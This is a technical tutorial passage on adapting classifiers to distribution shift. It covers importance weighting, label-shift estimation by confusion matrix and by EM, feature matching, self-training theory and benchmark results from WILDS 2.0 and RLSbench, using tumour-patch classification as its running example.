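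Kouw and Loog describe another method, based on nearest neighbours, that hides the problem in a different way. It assigns each test input to the closest training input, then weights each training example by the number of test inputs assigned to it. A dark, round patch always has a closest neighbour, however far away. If that neighbour is a dark, irregular tumour patch, the tumour patch gains weight because of a patch that may be healthy.

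### Importance weights in large neural networks

Shimodaira's result suggests that weights matter less for flexible models, and experiments with neural networks support this. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks of several architectures with weights that favoured one class over another by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

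The reason lies in the loss function. The usual logistic loss on a correctly classified example is about $e^{-m}$, where the margin $m$ measures how far the score lies on the correct side. Multiplying this loss by 256 has the same effect as lowering the margin by $\log 256 \approx 5.5$. That is a large change when margins are around 1 or 2. But a network that classifies every training example correctly can keep reducing its loss by scaling up all its scores, and once the margins are in the hundreds, a change of 5.5 hardly affects the decision boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, using the solutions that gradient descent tends towards when a model can separate its training data.

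Anything that keeps the margins small should therefore preserve the effect of the weights. Stopping training early preserves it, and L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, does so to some extent. Byrd and Lipton found that dropout did not preserve it, although dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, often serves the same purpose as L2. They call it perplexing that the strength of an importance weight depends on an apparently unrelated setting. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal features, to the settings that partly restore the effect.

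*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments with logistic regression and small networks on two-dimensional data, and with unbalanced samples from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The effect of weighting again faded with training. Weights remain useful for measuring a finished network's error, for example in validation, because a weighted average of errors doesn't depend on how the network was trained.

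### Adjusting predictions for label shift

Under label shift, $P(x \mid y)$ cancels from the ratio of joint probabilities, and the weight becomes $w(y) = P_{te}(y)/P_{tr}(y)$, one number for each class. With two classes, the only unknown is the share of positives in the test distribution, whereas covariate shift requires estimating a function over all possible images.

Nor does the learner have to retrain anything. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, start from the formula

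$$P_{te}(y \mid x) = \frac{w(y)\,P_{tr}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} w(y')\,P_{tr}(y' \mid x)},$$

which follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose half of the training patches were tumour, but only 20% of the new hospital's are. A patch with a score of 0.6 had odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of tumour. The new frequencies multiply these odds by 0.25, which gives 0.375 to 1, or a probability of about 0.27. The classifier should now call a patch "tumour" only if its original score is above 0.8.

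The hospital still has to find out that the share is 20%, and it has no labels.

### Estimating class frequencies with a confusion matrix

Suppose that on held-out training patches the classifier calls 90% of tumour patches positive (its true-positive rate) and 20% of healthy ones (its false-positive rate). At the new hospital it calls 34% of all patches positive. If tumour and healthy patches each look as they did before, the two rates still apply, and the share $\pi$ of tumour patches satisfies

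$$0.34 = 0.9\,\pi + 0.2\,(1 - \pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{0.34 - 0.2}{0.9 - 0.2} = 0.2.$$

Lipton and colleagues do the same calculation for $k$ classes. The learner trains a classifier on half of the labelled data and uses the other half to estimate the confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the probability that the classifier predicts class $i$ and the true class is $j$. It then measures the share $\mu_i$ of test inputs that the classifier assigns to each class $i$, and solves $C w = \mu$ for the weights $w$. Epidemiologists were using a similar method by 1966 to correct the results of imperfect screening tests.

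Apart from label shift, the method requires that every class in the test data also occurs in the training data, and that $C$ has an inverse. The classifier may be biased or inaccurate, but it must react differently to different classes. With probability close to 1 in large samples, the error of the estimated weights satisfies

$$\|\hat w - w\|^2 \le \frac{A}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2 \log n}{n} + \frac{k \log m}{m}\right),$$

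where $A$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of $C$, which is zero if the classifier cannot tell some classes apart. In the example, 1,000 independent test patches give the share of positive calls to within about 1.5 percentage points (one standard error). Dividing by $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ turns this into 2.1 points of tumour prevalence. A much weaker classifier, with rates of 0.55 and 0.45, would have a standard error of about 16 points from the same number of patches.

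Noise can also push an estimate below zero. If the classifier called only 17% of patches positive, the formula would give a prevalence of −4%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero, then retrain the classifier using the corrected weights. Given what Byrd and Lipton found later that year, using the weights to adjust the outputs seems safer than retraining when the network is large. Lipton and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for only ten passes through the data, so the weights may still have had an effect.

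### Expectation maximisation

A confusion matrix treats a score of 0.55 and a score of 0.99 alike, since both count as a positive call. Saerens and colleagues use the scores themselves and look for the class frequencies that make the test inputs most probable. Their procedure is an instance of expectation maximisation, or EM, a general method for fitting models with missing data:

1. Start with the class frequencies of the training data.
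2. Adjust every test input's score to the current frequencies, using the formula above.
3. Average the adjusted scores, and take the averages as the new frequencies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the frequencies stop changing.

Suppose the classifier from the example gives only two scores, and half of the training patches were tumour. A patch called positive then has an 82% chance of being tumour, and a patch called negative has an 11% chance. The classifier calls 34% of the new hospital's patches positive, so averaging these chances over all the patches gives a prevalence of 35%. Adjusting the scores to that prevalence and averaging again gives 28%. Further rounds give 25%, then 23%, and the estimates converge to 20%. With only two scores, EM gives the same answer as the confusion matrix. With finer scores, EM can use the extra information they contain.

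EM also requires calibrated scores, so that, for example, 60% of the training-distribution patches with a score of 0.6 are tumour. Suppose the classifier makes the same calls but reports 0.99 for each positive and 0.01 for each negative. EM then converges to 34%, because such scores imply that almost every call is right. The confusion matrix still gives 20%, since it uses error rates measured on held-out labels.

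Modern neural networks are often overconfident in this way. Tian, Zhang and Zhao (2023) recount in *ELSA* that EM did badly with the raw outputs of neural networks, but estimated the weights better than confusion-matrix methods after calibration. A typical calibration step divides the network's raw scores by a constant and adds an offset for each class. It chooses both using held-out labelled data from the training distribution, so it needs no test labels.

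Tian and colleagues object that calibrated EM's results depend on which calibration method is used. Their own method picks a function of the input and looks for class weights that make the function's weighted average over the training data equal its average over the test data. A version of the confusion-matrix method that uses predicted probabilities instead of predicted classes is essentially a special case. Using a function chosen to reduce the variance of the estimate, they report results competitive with calibrated EM, with less computation and no calibration step.

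Saerens and colleagues tested both older methods on three sets of medical records. They trained small networks on 50 cases from each class, then removed cases from the test sets until 20% belonged to the rarer class.

| Data set | Estimate by EM | Estimate by confusion matrix | Accuracy before | After EM | After confusion matrix | With true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
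| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 79.1% |

Always predicting the more common class would have been 80% accurate on the diabetes and liver disorder test sets, so the gains there are less impressive than they look. Even with the true class frequencies, neither network reached 80%, presumably because they produced poor scores after training on only 100 cases. On artificial data, the estimates were barely worse with 100 test cases than with 1,000, but somewhat worse with a smaller training set.

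When nothing had shifted, adjusting the outputs lowered accuracy on the artificial data from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend running a likelihood-ratio test before adjusting. If the class frequencies have not changed, twice the logarithm of the ratio of the likelihood with the new frequencies to the likelihood with the old ones approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k - 1$ degrees of freedom. In their experiment, the test was significant in all ten runs for each of eight shifted frequencies, and in none of the ten runs without a shift.

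These methods use the test inputs only to estimate the weights. In *Theory-inspired Label Shift Adaptation via Aligned Distribution Mixture*, Fan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) also train on the test inputs. They first reweight the training data to match the estimated class frequencies in the test set, then mix the two sets. They warn against pooling the sets without reweighting, as semi-supervised learning does. For example, an equal mixture of a balanced training set and a test set with 20% tumour has 35% tumour, so a classifier fitted to it would change the score of 0.6 to 0.45 instead of 0.27.

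### The same 34% under other assumptions

All of this assumes that the shift is label shift. Suppose the prevalence at the new hospital is still 50%, but the classifier now detects only 48% of tumour patches. It will call $0.5 \times 0.48 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 34\%$ of patches positive, the same as before. The following table compares three explanations of the 34%. The covariate shift explanation treats the classifier's call as the only input.

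| What changed | Tumour prevalence | Chance of tumour after a positive call | Chance of tumour after a negative call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour became rarer (label shift) | 20% | 53% | 3% |
| Patches that trigger a positive call became rarer (covariate shift) | 35% | 82% | 11% |
| The classifier misses more tumours | 50% | 71% | 39% |

A hospital that assumes label shift will conclude that a patch the classifier calls negative has a 3% chance of being tumour. If the third explanation is true, the chance is 39%. In that case the correction makes the estimate worse, because the unadjusted classifier would have reported 11%.

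Checking the test inputs as well as the classifier's calls can sometimes show that the label shift assumption is wrong. Under label shift, the test inputs must be a mixture of the old tumour patches and the old healthy patches. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the training examples by the estimated class weights, then comparing the weighted averages of many features with their averages over the test inputs. A difference larger than sampling error counts against label shift. A heavier stain would probably fail this check because it produces shades that no mixture of the old patches contains. Calling fewer than 20% or more than 90% of a large sample positive would also count against label shift, since no prevalence could produce that with the old rates.

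Passing the check proves much less. Suppose that 60% of the tumour patches at the new hospital look exactly like healthy tissue and the other 40% look like the old tumours. The classifier's true-positive rate is then $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.48$. With a prevalence of 50%, 20% of all patches look like the old tumours and 80% look healthy. Label shift to a prevalence of 20% would produce the same distribution of images, so no number of unlabelled patches can distinguish the two cases. The likelihood-ratio test would likewise indicate a significant change in the class frequencies, although they had not changed.

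A pathologist who labelled 100 patches with negative calls could settle the matter easily, by finding either about 3 tumours or about 39.

### Shifts in a label together with another attribute

The label shift assumption can also fail because the mix of cases within a class changes. In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Murphy and colleagues (2022) weaken the assumption to allow for this. They add an attribute $z$, such as the patient's sex, and assume that $P(x \mid y, z)$ stays the same while the joint frequencies $P(y, z)$ may change in any way.

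Suppose 80% of the training patients with fluid around the lungs are men, 80% of those without it are women, and these proportions are reversed at a new hospital. Half of the patients at each hospital have the condition, so the label frequencies are the same and ordinary label-shift correction would change nothing. But if a man's X-ray is uninformative apart from revealing his sex, his chance of having the condition is 80% at the old hospital and 20% at the new one. A classifier designed to ignore sex would give him a 50% chance at both.

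The method of Sun and colleagues treats each pair $(y, z)$ as a separate class. It trains a classifier to predict the pair, calibrates it, and runs EM on the unlabelled test inputs to estimate the new frequencies of the pairs. It then sums the adjusted probabilities over $z$ to get the probability of each label. Because there can be many pairs, the method can also add a small number of imaginary cases to each pair at every step, which keeps the estimates away from extremes.

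They tested this on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with fluid around the lungs as the label and sex as the attribute. They resampled the data to build 21 distributions, in which the correlation between the two ranged from perfect in one direction to perfect in the other. The method outperformed both the unadapted model and a classifier trained on data in which sex and disease were independent, and came close to a version given the true frequencies. Because resampling guarantees that the assumption holds, the experiment shows how well the method works under that assumption, but not how often the assumption holds in hospitals.

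The method needs the attribute recorded in the training data, and every pair of label and attribute that occurs in the test data must also occur in the training data. The hospital therefore can't be the attribute if the test patches come from a new hospital, because no training patch shows what that hospital's tumours look like.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* removes the need to record the attribute. It assumes that each class consists of several unknown subclasses and that only the subclass frequencies change. The algorithm estimates the new frequencies from unlabelled test data and adjusts the classifier's outputs without retraining.

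Modelling the subclasses can help in some of the cases in which a classifier starts to miss tumours. Suppose the classifier detects 95% of a conspicuous type and 45% of a subtle one. If the subtle type rises from 10% to 94% of all tumour patches, the true-positive rate falls from 0.90 to 0.48. A learner with a good model of the subclasses could detect that many test patches resemble the subtle type and correctly estimate the tumour prevalence at 50%. This works only if subtle tumours differ from healthy tissue in some feature that the model uses.

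## Do large unlabelled test sets help when the kind of shift is unknown?

A hospital that doesn't know whether its patients, its disease rates or its stains are different can't choose between the corrections described so far. It may still have hundreds of thousands of unlabelled patches, and a neural network can train on them without anyone first deciding what kind of shift it is. Many of the methods for doing this minimise the sum of two losses,

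$$L(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i), y_i\big) + \gamma\, L_U(h),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual loss on a labelled training example, $L_U$ depends on the unlabelled test inputs, and $\gamma$ sets how much they count. The user doesn't have to state an assumption about the shift, but each choice of $L_U$ works only if a particular one holds.

### Matching the features of training and test inputs

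A neural network $h$ turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $f(x)$, and a final layer $g$ predicts a label from them, so $h(x) = g(f(x))$. Feature matching trains $f$ so that the features have similar distributions at the two hospitals. This reduces the divergence term in the upper bound of Ben-David and colleagues but does nothing to keep the bound's $\lambda$ term small.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares means and covariances. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues tested,

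$$L_U = \|\mu_{tr} - \mu_{te}\|^2 + \|\Sigma_{tr} - \Sigma_{te}\|_F^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the average feature vector in a batch of inputs, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, and the second term adds up the squared differences between the matrices' entries.

DANN, a domain-adversarial neural network, goes further and tries to match the whole distribution. It trains a second network, the discriminator $d$, to estimate from the features whether an input came from the training set. A similar classifier supplied the importance weights in the previous section, but here the features have to make its task as hard as possible:

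$$L_U = -\min_d \left[ -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log d\big(f(x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log\Big(1 - d\big(f(x'_j)\big)\Big) \right].$$

If the best discriminator does no better than chance, the expression in brackets is at its maximum, $2 \log 2 \approx 1.39$, and the two feature distributions are the same. In practice, DANN updates both networks a little at a time instead of finding the best discriminator at every step.

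Matching can fix shifts that a cluster-based method can't. In the earlier example, darkness scores averaged 3 for healthy patches and 7 for tumour patches, and a heavy stain added 4 to every score, so the old classifier labelled nearly every patch as tumour. If the two classes are equally common at both hospitals, shifting the test scores until their mean matches the training mean removes the extra 4 points, and the old threshold works again.

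### Errors from matching when class frequencies differ

Suppose instead that the stain is unchanged, but only 20% of the new hospital's patches are tumour, compared with 50% in training. The mean score falls from 5 to 3.8. Matching the means adds 1.2 to every score, which pushes about 13% of the healthy patches over the threshold. The error rate rises from 0.2% without adaptation to about 10%.

More powerful matching makes this worse. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, any rule that uses them will call the same share $q$ of patches tumour at both. Its error rate must be at least $|q - 0.5|$ at the old hospital and at least $|q - 0.2|$ at the new one. With $\pi$ for the share of tumour patches, this gives

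$$e_{tr}(h) + e_{te}(h) \ge |\pi_{tr} - \pi_{te}| = 0.3.$$

A network with perfectly matched features and no training errors therefore has an error rate of at least 30% at the new hospital.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a similar limit that also covers imperfect matching:

$$e_{tr}(h) + e_{te}(h) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(\text{labels}) - d_{JS}(\text{features})\Big)^2.$$

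Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The limit applies when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. It is often loose. With perfect matching and the frequencies above, it gives a minimum error of about 4%, while the direct count gives 30%. But it shows that for given class frequencies, better matching raises the minimum error. The proof also holds if the network uses a different $f$ for each hospital.

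Equal class frequencies remove this limit, but matching can still fail because the network can swap the features of healthy and tumour patches. In a numerical example from Zhao and colleagues, one rule classifies every input correctly before matching. After matching, every rule's training and test error rates add up to 100%, so matching has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

They also trained DANN to recognise digits across three collections, two of handwritten digits and one of photographed house numbers, whose digit frequencies differ. In each of the four runs they plot, test accuracy rose steeply for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept improving. Other kinds of overtraining could produce the same curve, so this is only weak evidence for the theory. Whatever its cause, the decline is a practical problem because a user without test labels can't tell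 when accuracy peaks.

One remedy is to match the distributions less strictly. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) proposes limiting only how much more common any feature may be at test time than in training. In the example, healthy patches go from 50% to 80%, so a limit of 1.6 would allow the change without moving either class's features. The user has to guess this limit. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls plain matching fundamentally flawed when label frequencies differ. It adds importance weights to DANN to correct for the difference.

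### Training on the model's own predictions

Self-training uses the model's own predictions on test inputs as pseudo-labels. Its loss is

$$L_U = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{confidence}_j \ge \tau\big]\; \ell\Big(h\big(A(x'_j)\big),\, \tilde y_j\Big),$$

where $\tilde y_j$ is the pseudo-label, $\tau$ is a threshold below which the method ignores a prediction, and $A$ is a random alteration, or augmentation, that should leave the true label unchanged. For images, $A$ might flip the picture, rotate it slightly, change its colours or blank out a square.

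Sagawa and colleagues compared three versions. Pseudo-Label uses the current network to make new pseudo-labels for every batch, then trains on the same altered images it has just labelled. Early predictions are often wrong, so the weight $\gamma$ starts at zero and reaches its full value after 40% of training.

FixMatch also makes new pseudo-labels for every batch, but it uses two copies of each image. It takes the pseudo-label from a copy that is either unchanged or flipped, then trains the network to predict that label for a heavily altered copy. The weight on the pseudo-label loss stays constant because few predictions pass the confidence threshold early in training.

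Noisy Student works more slowly. It trains a teacher network to completion on the labelled data, then uses it to pseudo-label all the test inputs, with no confidence threshold. A student network then trains on both sets, with heavily altered inputs and dropout. The student becomes the next teacher, and the cycle repeats.

The alterations matter because training a model only to reproduce its own labels would not change it. Suppose the new stain adds 1.5 to each darkness score and the classes are equally common. The old threshold of 5 misclassifies 24% of the healthy patches, but it agrees with every pseudo-label because it produced them. Now add a penalty for each patch whose predicted label would change if its score moved by 0.35. About 15% of patches incur this penalty when the threshold is 5, but fewer than 1% do when it is 6.5, in the gap between the classes. Moving the threshold to 6.5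 contradicts 12% of the pseudo-labels, nearly all of which were wrong. If each contradicted pseudo-label adds the same penalty, the total is lower there, so training moves the threshold to about 6.5.

If the stain adds 4, calling everything tumour incurs almost no penalty of either kind, so the learner keeps its mistake.

### When self-training corrects its errors

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They call two inputs neighbours if small alterations can make them coincide, and write $N(V)$ for all the neighbours of a set of inputs $V$. The test distribution $P_i$ of class $i$ satisfies expansion with factor $c$ if, for every sufficiently small set $V$,

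$$P_i\big(N(V)\big) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\}.$$

Expansion rules out small groups of inputs that are isolated from the rest of their class. Under a second condition, separation, the alterations can change the true label of at most a fraction $\mu$ of the inputs.

The learner minimises a weighted sum of two quantities: how often it contradicts the pseudo-labels, and how often an alteration changes its prediction. If the pseudo-labels are wrong for less than a third of every class, and sets up to the size of the worst class's errors expand by a factor of more than 3, the resulting classifier $\hat h$ satisfies

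$$e_{te}(\hat h) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\, e_{te}(\text{pseudo-labels}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

In this formula, $c$ is also at most 1 divided by the worst class's error rate. With 12% of the pseudo-labels wrong in each class, $c = 6$ and $\mu = 1\%$, the error falls from 12% to at most 7.2%.

Suppose the new classifier repeats wrong pseudo-labels on some set of patches. By expansion, this set has many neighbours of the same class, most of them with correct pseudo-labels. A classifier that gives neighbours the same label would have to mislabel all of these neighbours too, contradicting their correct pseudo-labels. If the set is large, this raises the training loss more than correcting the original mistakes would, so the trained classifier can repeat the mistakes only on a small set.

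The theorem doesn't assume a particular kind of shift. The training distribution affects the result only through the accuracy of the pseudo-labels, so the change may be in staining, patients or class frequencies. The old classifier must still be right about more than two thirds of every class, and the test inputs must satisfy the other two conditions. An unlabelled sample can't confirm that the classifier is this accurate on every class. The classifier that was 70.8% accurate at a new hospital could have misclassified 29% of each class, which meets the condition, or 10% of healthy patches and 48% of tumour patches, which exceeds the limit for tumour patches.

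Expansion is also hard to check, because it concerns the whole distribution, and any two real images in a sample are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, an image generator, because they could search all its possible outputs for neighbours of a misclassified picture. They found correctly classified pictures much closer to it than any in a sample of 100,000. This makes expansion plausible for generated photographs, but much less is known about images of tissue.

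The theorem needs far less data than the box-counting method of Ben-David and Urner, whose sample size grows exponentially with the number of features. If a neural network can separate the classes with a wide margin, the number of unlabelled inputs needed grows only polynomially. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes another result in which, with $d$ input variables, a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$ brings the error within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. This result also requires the first pseudo-labels to have an error rate below a fixed constant.

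A large shift can still be manageable if it happens slowly and unlabelled data are available from along the way. Wei and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Kumar and colleagues of self-training over a series of time steps, which assumes a small Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far the inputs have to move) between consecutive steps. In the darkness example, suppose the stain grows heavier by 1 point a year for four years. After the first year, the old threshold misclassifies about 8% of the healthy patches, and self-training can move it from 5 to about 6. Repeating this each year brings it to 9, the correct threshold for the final stain. A hospital that adapts only at the end, without unlabelled slides from the years in between, starts with 99.8% of its healthy patches misclassified.

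### Pre-training on the test inputs

Self-supervised pre-training avoids pseudo-labels by training the network on a task that needs no labels. The network first learns features from the unlabelled test inputs. It then gets a new final layer and trains on the labelled training examples as usual, so the two losses apply one after the other instead of together.

For images, SwAV sorts pictures into clusters and asks the network to put two altered copies of the same picture, $a$ and $b$, into the same cluster. Its loss is

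$$-\sum_k q_k(a)\log p_k(b) - \sum_k q_k(b)\log p_k(a),$$

where $p_k$ is the network's predicted probability of cluster $k$, and $q_k$ is a target that spreads each batch evenly over the clusters. Without some such constraint, the network could put every picture into one cluster. Sagawa and colleagues used about ten clusters per class, so a class can have several distinct appearances.

For text, masked language modelling hides some of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the network to restore them. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $w_t$ the original token at position $t$, the loss is $-\sum_{t \in M} \log p(w_t \mid \text{the altered text})$. Sagawa and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens. They replaced most of these with a blank marker, swapped some for random tokens and left the other selected tokens unchanged.

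The features that help with these tasks must also be useful for the real labels, and a given class must end up with similar features at both hospitals. SwAV makes this more likely when the hospitals differ in staining, because it randomly changes a picture's colours or turns it grey, so the network learns to group patches by something other than colour. These changes would do harm if colour determined the label.

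### The WILDS 2.0 experiments

In December 2021, Sagawa and colleagues tested all of these methods on WILDS 2.0, which adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight data sets from *WILDS*. These data sets involve shifts to new hospitals, countries, cameras or customers, whereas earlier comparisons had mostly used artificial shifts, such as from photographs to sketches.

For each method and data set, they tried ten random settings and kept the one that did best on labelled data from a third distribution. They then repeated the training three to ten times. In total, this took more than 600 runs and 7,000 hours on graphics processors. Methods that used unlabelled data received about twice as much computation as plain training, which used only the labelled examples.

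The table gives the average results on the test distribution. The unlabelled inputs came from the test distribution except in the tasks on animals and toxic comments. Plain training includes augmentation in the four image tasks at the top. "Pre-training" means SwAV for images and masked language modelling for text. The last column gives the results of plain training that also used the "unlabelled" inputs with their true labels.

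| Task and measure | Plain | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pre-training | True labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour patches, accuracy (%) | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 | – |
| Land use from satellites, accuracy in the worst region (%) | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| Animals in camera traps, F1 score averaged over species | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 44.0 |
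| Wealth from satellites, correlation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 | – |
| Finding wheat heads, accuracy (%) | 50.5 | – | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – | – |
| Activity of molecules, average precision (%) | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – | – |
| Toxic comments, accuracy in the worst group (%) | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Product reviews, accuracy for the 10th-percentile user (%) | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 | 56.4 |

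Unlabelled data clearly helped in only two of the eight tasks, tumour patches and land use. Pseudo-Label's lead of 0.3 points on toxic comments is much smaller than the variation between its runs. In most other cells the extra data made the result worse. DANN and Pseudo-Label, for example, each lost about 14 points on tumour patches.

Augmentation alone had already raised the accuracy of plain training on tumour patches from 70.8% to 82.0%, without using any patches from the new hospital. Random colour changes resemble differences in staining, so choosing this augmentation in effect built knowledge of the expected shift into the training. SwAV then added another 9.4 points, bringing accuracy to 91.4%, close to the 92.3% it reached on the training hospitals.

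Some of that gain may come from pre-training in general rather than from using the new hospital's data. The networks for this task started from random parameters, and SwAV was the only method that pre-trained them. A version pre-trained on the 1.8 million unlabelled patches from the training hospitals would have separated the two effects, but Sagawa and colleagues did not report one. On the land-use task, where every network started from parameters pre-trained on ImageNet photographs, SwAV gained only 1.5 points.

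Plain training on tumour patches also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. With at most ten runs, the standard error of its average is at least 2.3 points. Noisy Student's lead of 4.7 points is about two standard errors, while SwAV's is about four. Both methods varied much less between runs, with standard deviations of about 2 points, which matters to a hospital that will train only one model.

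FixMatch's failure is surprising because it did well on DomainNet, an older benchmark that Sagawa and colleagues used to check their code. The task there was to recognise objects in sketches after training on labelled photographs. FixMatch raised accuracy from 35.9% to 50.2%, while Noisy Student reached only 39.7%. On tumour patches, Noisy Student did better than FixMatch. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that FixMatch suffers from making pseudo-labels from the start of training, before the network is accurate. This fits the theory, which guarantees an improvement only if the first pseudo-labels are accurate enough, but it is unclear why starting so early did no harm on sketches. The DomainNet networks had ImageNet pre-training, which may have made their early predictions better. Sagawa and colleagues also followed common practice on that benchmark by choosing the settings using labelled sketches,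 which a real user would not have.

A difference in class frequencies might explain part of the losses of DANN and Pseudo-Label. Half of the labelled patches contain tumour, but a random sample from a slide is usually mostly healthy tissue. If the unlabelled patches had that mix, both methods could perform worse. DANN would be matching features between sets with different class frequencies, and most of Pseudo-Label's pseudo-labels would be for one class.

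In the camera-trap task, the 819,120 unlabelled images came from different cameras than the test images. About 13% of them showed species that don't occur in the labelled data, so any pseudo-label for these images was bound to be wrong. With their true labels, and with the unknown species removed, the unlabelled images still raised the score from 32.2 to 44.0. In the land-use task, true labels raised accuracy by 23.9 points, and the best method without them achieved about an eighth of that gain.

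The text tasks are a weaker test of the methods, because there was little accuracy to gain. Even training on the true star ratings of 268,761 reviews by the test users raised accuracy by only 2.2 points. Masked language modelling may also have failed because the starting model had already been trained on a lot of similar text. Earlier work had found it useful for more specialised writing, such as biomedical papers.

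All the successes came in tasks with good augmentation. Sagawa and colleagues used no augmentation for molecules or text, and they left it out for wheat heads because cropping or shifting an image would also change the correct answer. The theory of Wei and colleagues gives a reason to expect this pattern, because without alterations that preserve the label, an input has too few neighbours with correct pseudo-labels to correct a wrong one. Augmentation isn't sufficient, though, since no method beat plain training at estimating wealth. Even SwAV, which doesn't depend on the form of the labels, scored slightly lower.

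### When class frequencies change as well

Most of these benchmarks keep class frequencies roughly constant, which favours methods that match features. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) removed this advantage by resampling test sets to change how common each class was. It used 14 data sets of images, text and tables, including the tumour and land-use tasks, and kept the natural differences in how each class looks. Garg and colleagues call this combination relaxed label shift, because the inputs within a class may change a little while class frequencies may change in any way.

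A number $\alpha$ controls how severe the change is, and smaller values make it more severe. If two classes were equally common to begin with, $\alpha = 10$ usually leaves both well represented. At $\alpha = 0.5$, one class makes up less than 10% of the test set in about six out of ten draws. Using four values of $\alpha$, plus the original class frequencies, Garg and colleagues built 560 pairs of training and test distributions and trained more than 30,000 models with 13 methods.

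The methods often beat plain training when class frequencies change little or not at all. At $\alpha = 0.5$, however, all the popular ones except Noisy Student did worse than plain training. DANN's failure was expected from theory, but self-training failed too. If 95% of the test inputs belong to one class, most of the pseudo-labels do too, and the network learns to favour that class or to stop predicting the rare one.

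Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any method. One balances the classes during training, and the other adjusts the finished classifier to the class frequencies of the test set. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Balance the classes in the labelled training data.
2. Before each pass through the data, pseudo-label the test inputs and resample them so that every predicted class is equally common.
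3. Train for one pass with the chosen method.
4. After the last pass, estimate the true class frequencies of the test set with a label-shift method, and adjust the classifier's outputs to them.

The last step uses the formula of Saerens and colleagues from the previous section. The estimate is strictly invalid here because the inputs within each class have changed, but it still helped. Under large changes in class frequencies, the corrections often added 2 to 10 percentage points, and they subtracted less than half a point when the frequencies had not changed. For images and tables, estimates from an adapted classifier were also better than those from an unadapted one. This suggests using adaptation to handle the changed appearance of each class and the label-shift correction to handle its frequency.

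Methods designed for this situation, such as the importance-weighted versions of DANN, did worse than ordinary methods with the two corrections. The weighted versions improved on the original DANN but often did worse than plain training when the change was severe.

No method was best everywhere. With the corrections, FixMatch did best on images overall, despite its poor results in the WILDS 2.0 study. Plain training with adjusted outputs did best on text, and CDANN, a variant of DANN whose discriminator also takes the predicted class into account, did best on tables. Garg and colleagues chose settings using held-out training data instead of a third distribution. They found that the choice of rule for when to stop training could change accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tables, which is as much as many of the gains that papers report for new methods.

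Garg and colleagues changed the class frequencies in *RLSbench* by resampling, so the frequencies change independently of everything else. In hospitals, class frequencies tend to change together with other factors. Garg and colleagues mention that during the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatment protocols, patients' ages and the virus itself. An epidemic that also changes what a typical case looks like could be harder to correct for than the average pair in the benchmark.

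### Large pre-trained models

Networks with much broader pre-training have since become the usual starting point. *PAS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate test accuracy before adapting, summarises comparisons from 2022 and 2023 of how this affects adaptation. In one, the best pre-trained networks outperformed the best adaptation methods without any training on test inputs. Older adaptation methods also did better than newer ones when used with a modern pre-trained network, which suggests that some of the apparent progress had depended on the networks used. Tang and Jia compared methods for adapting from computer-generated images to real ones and found that, without pre-training, none beat a network trained only on the labelled images.

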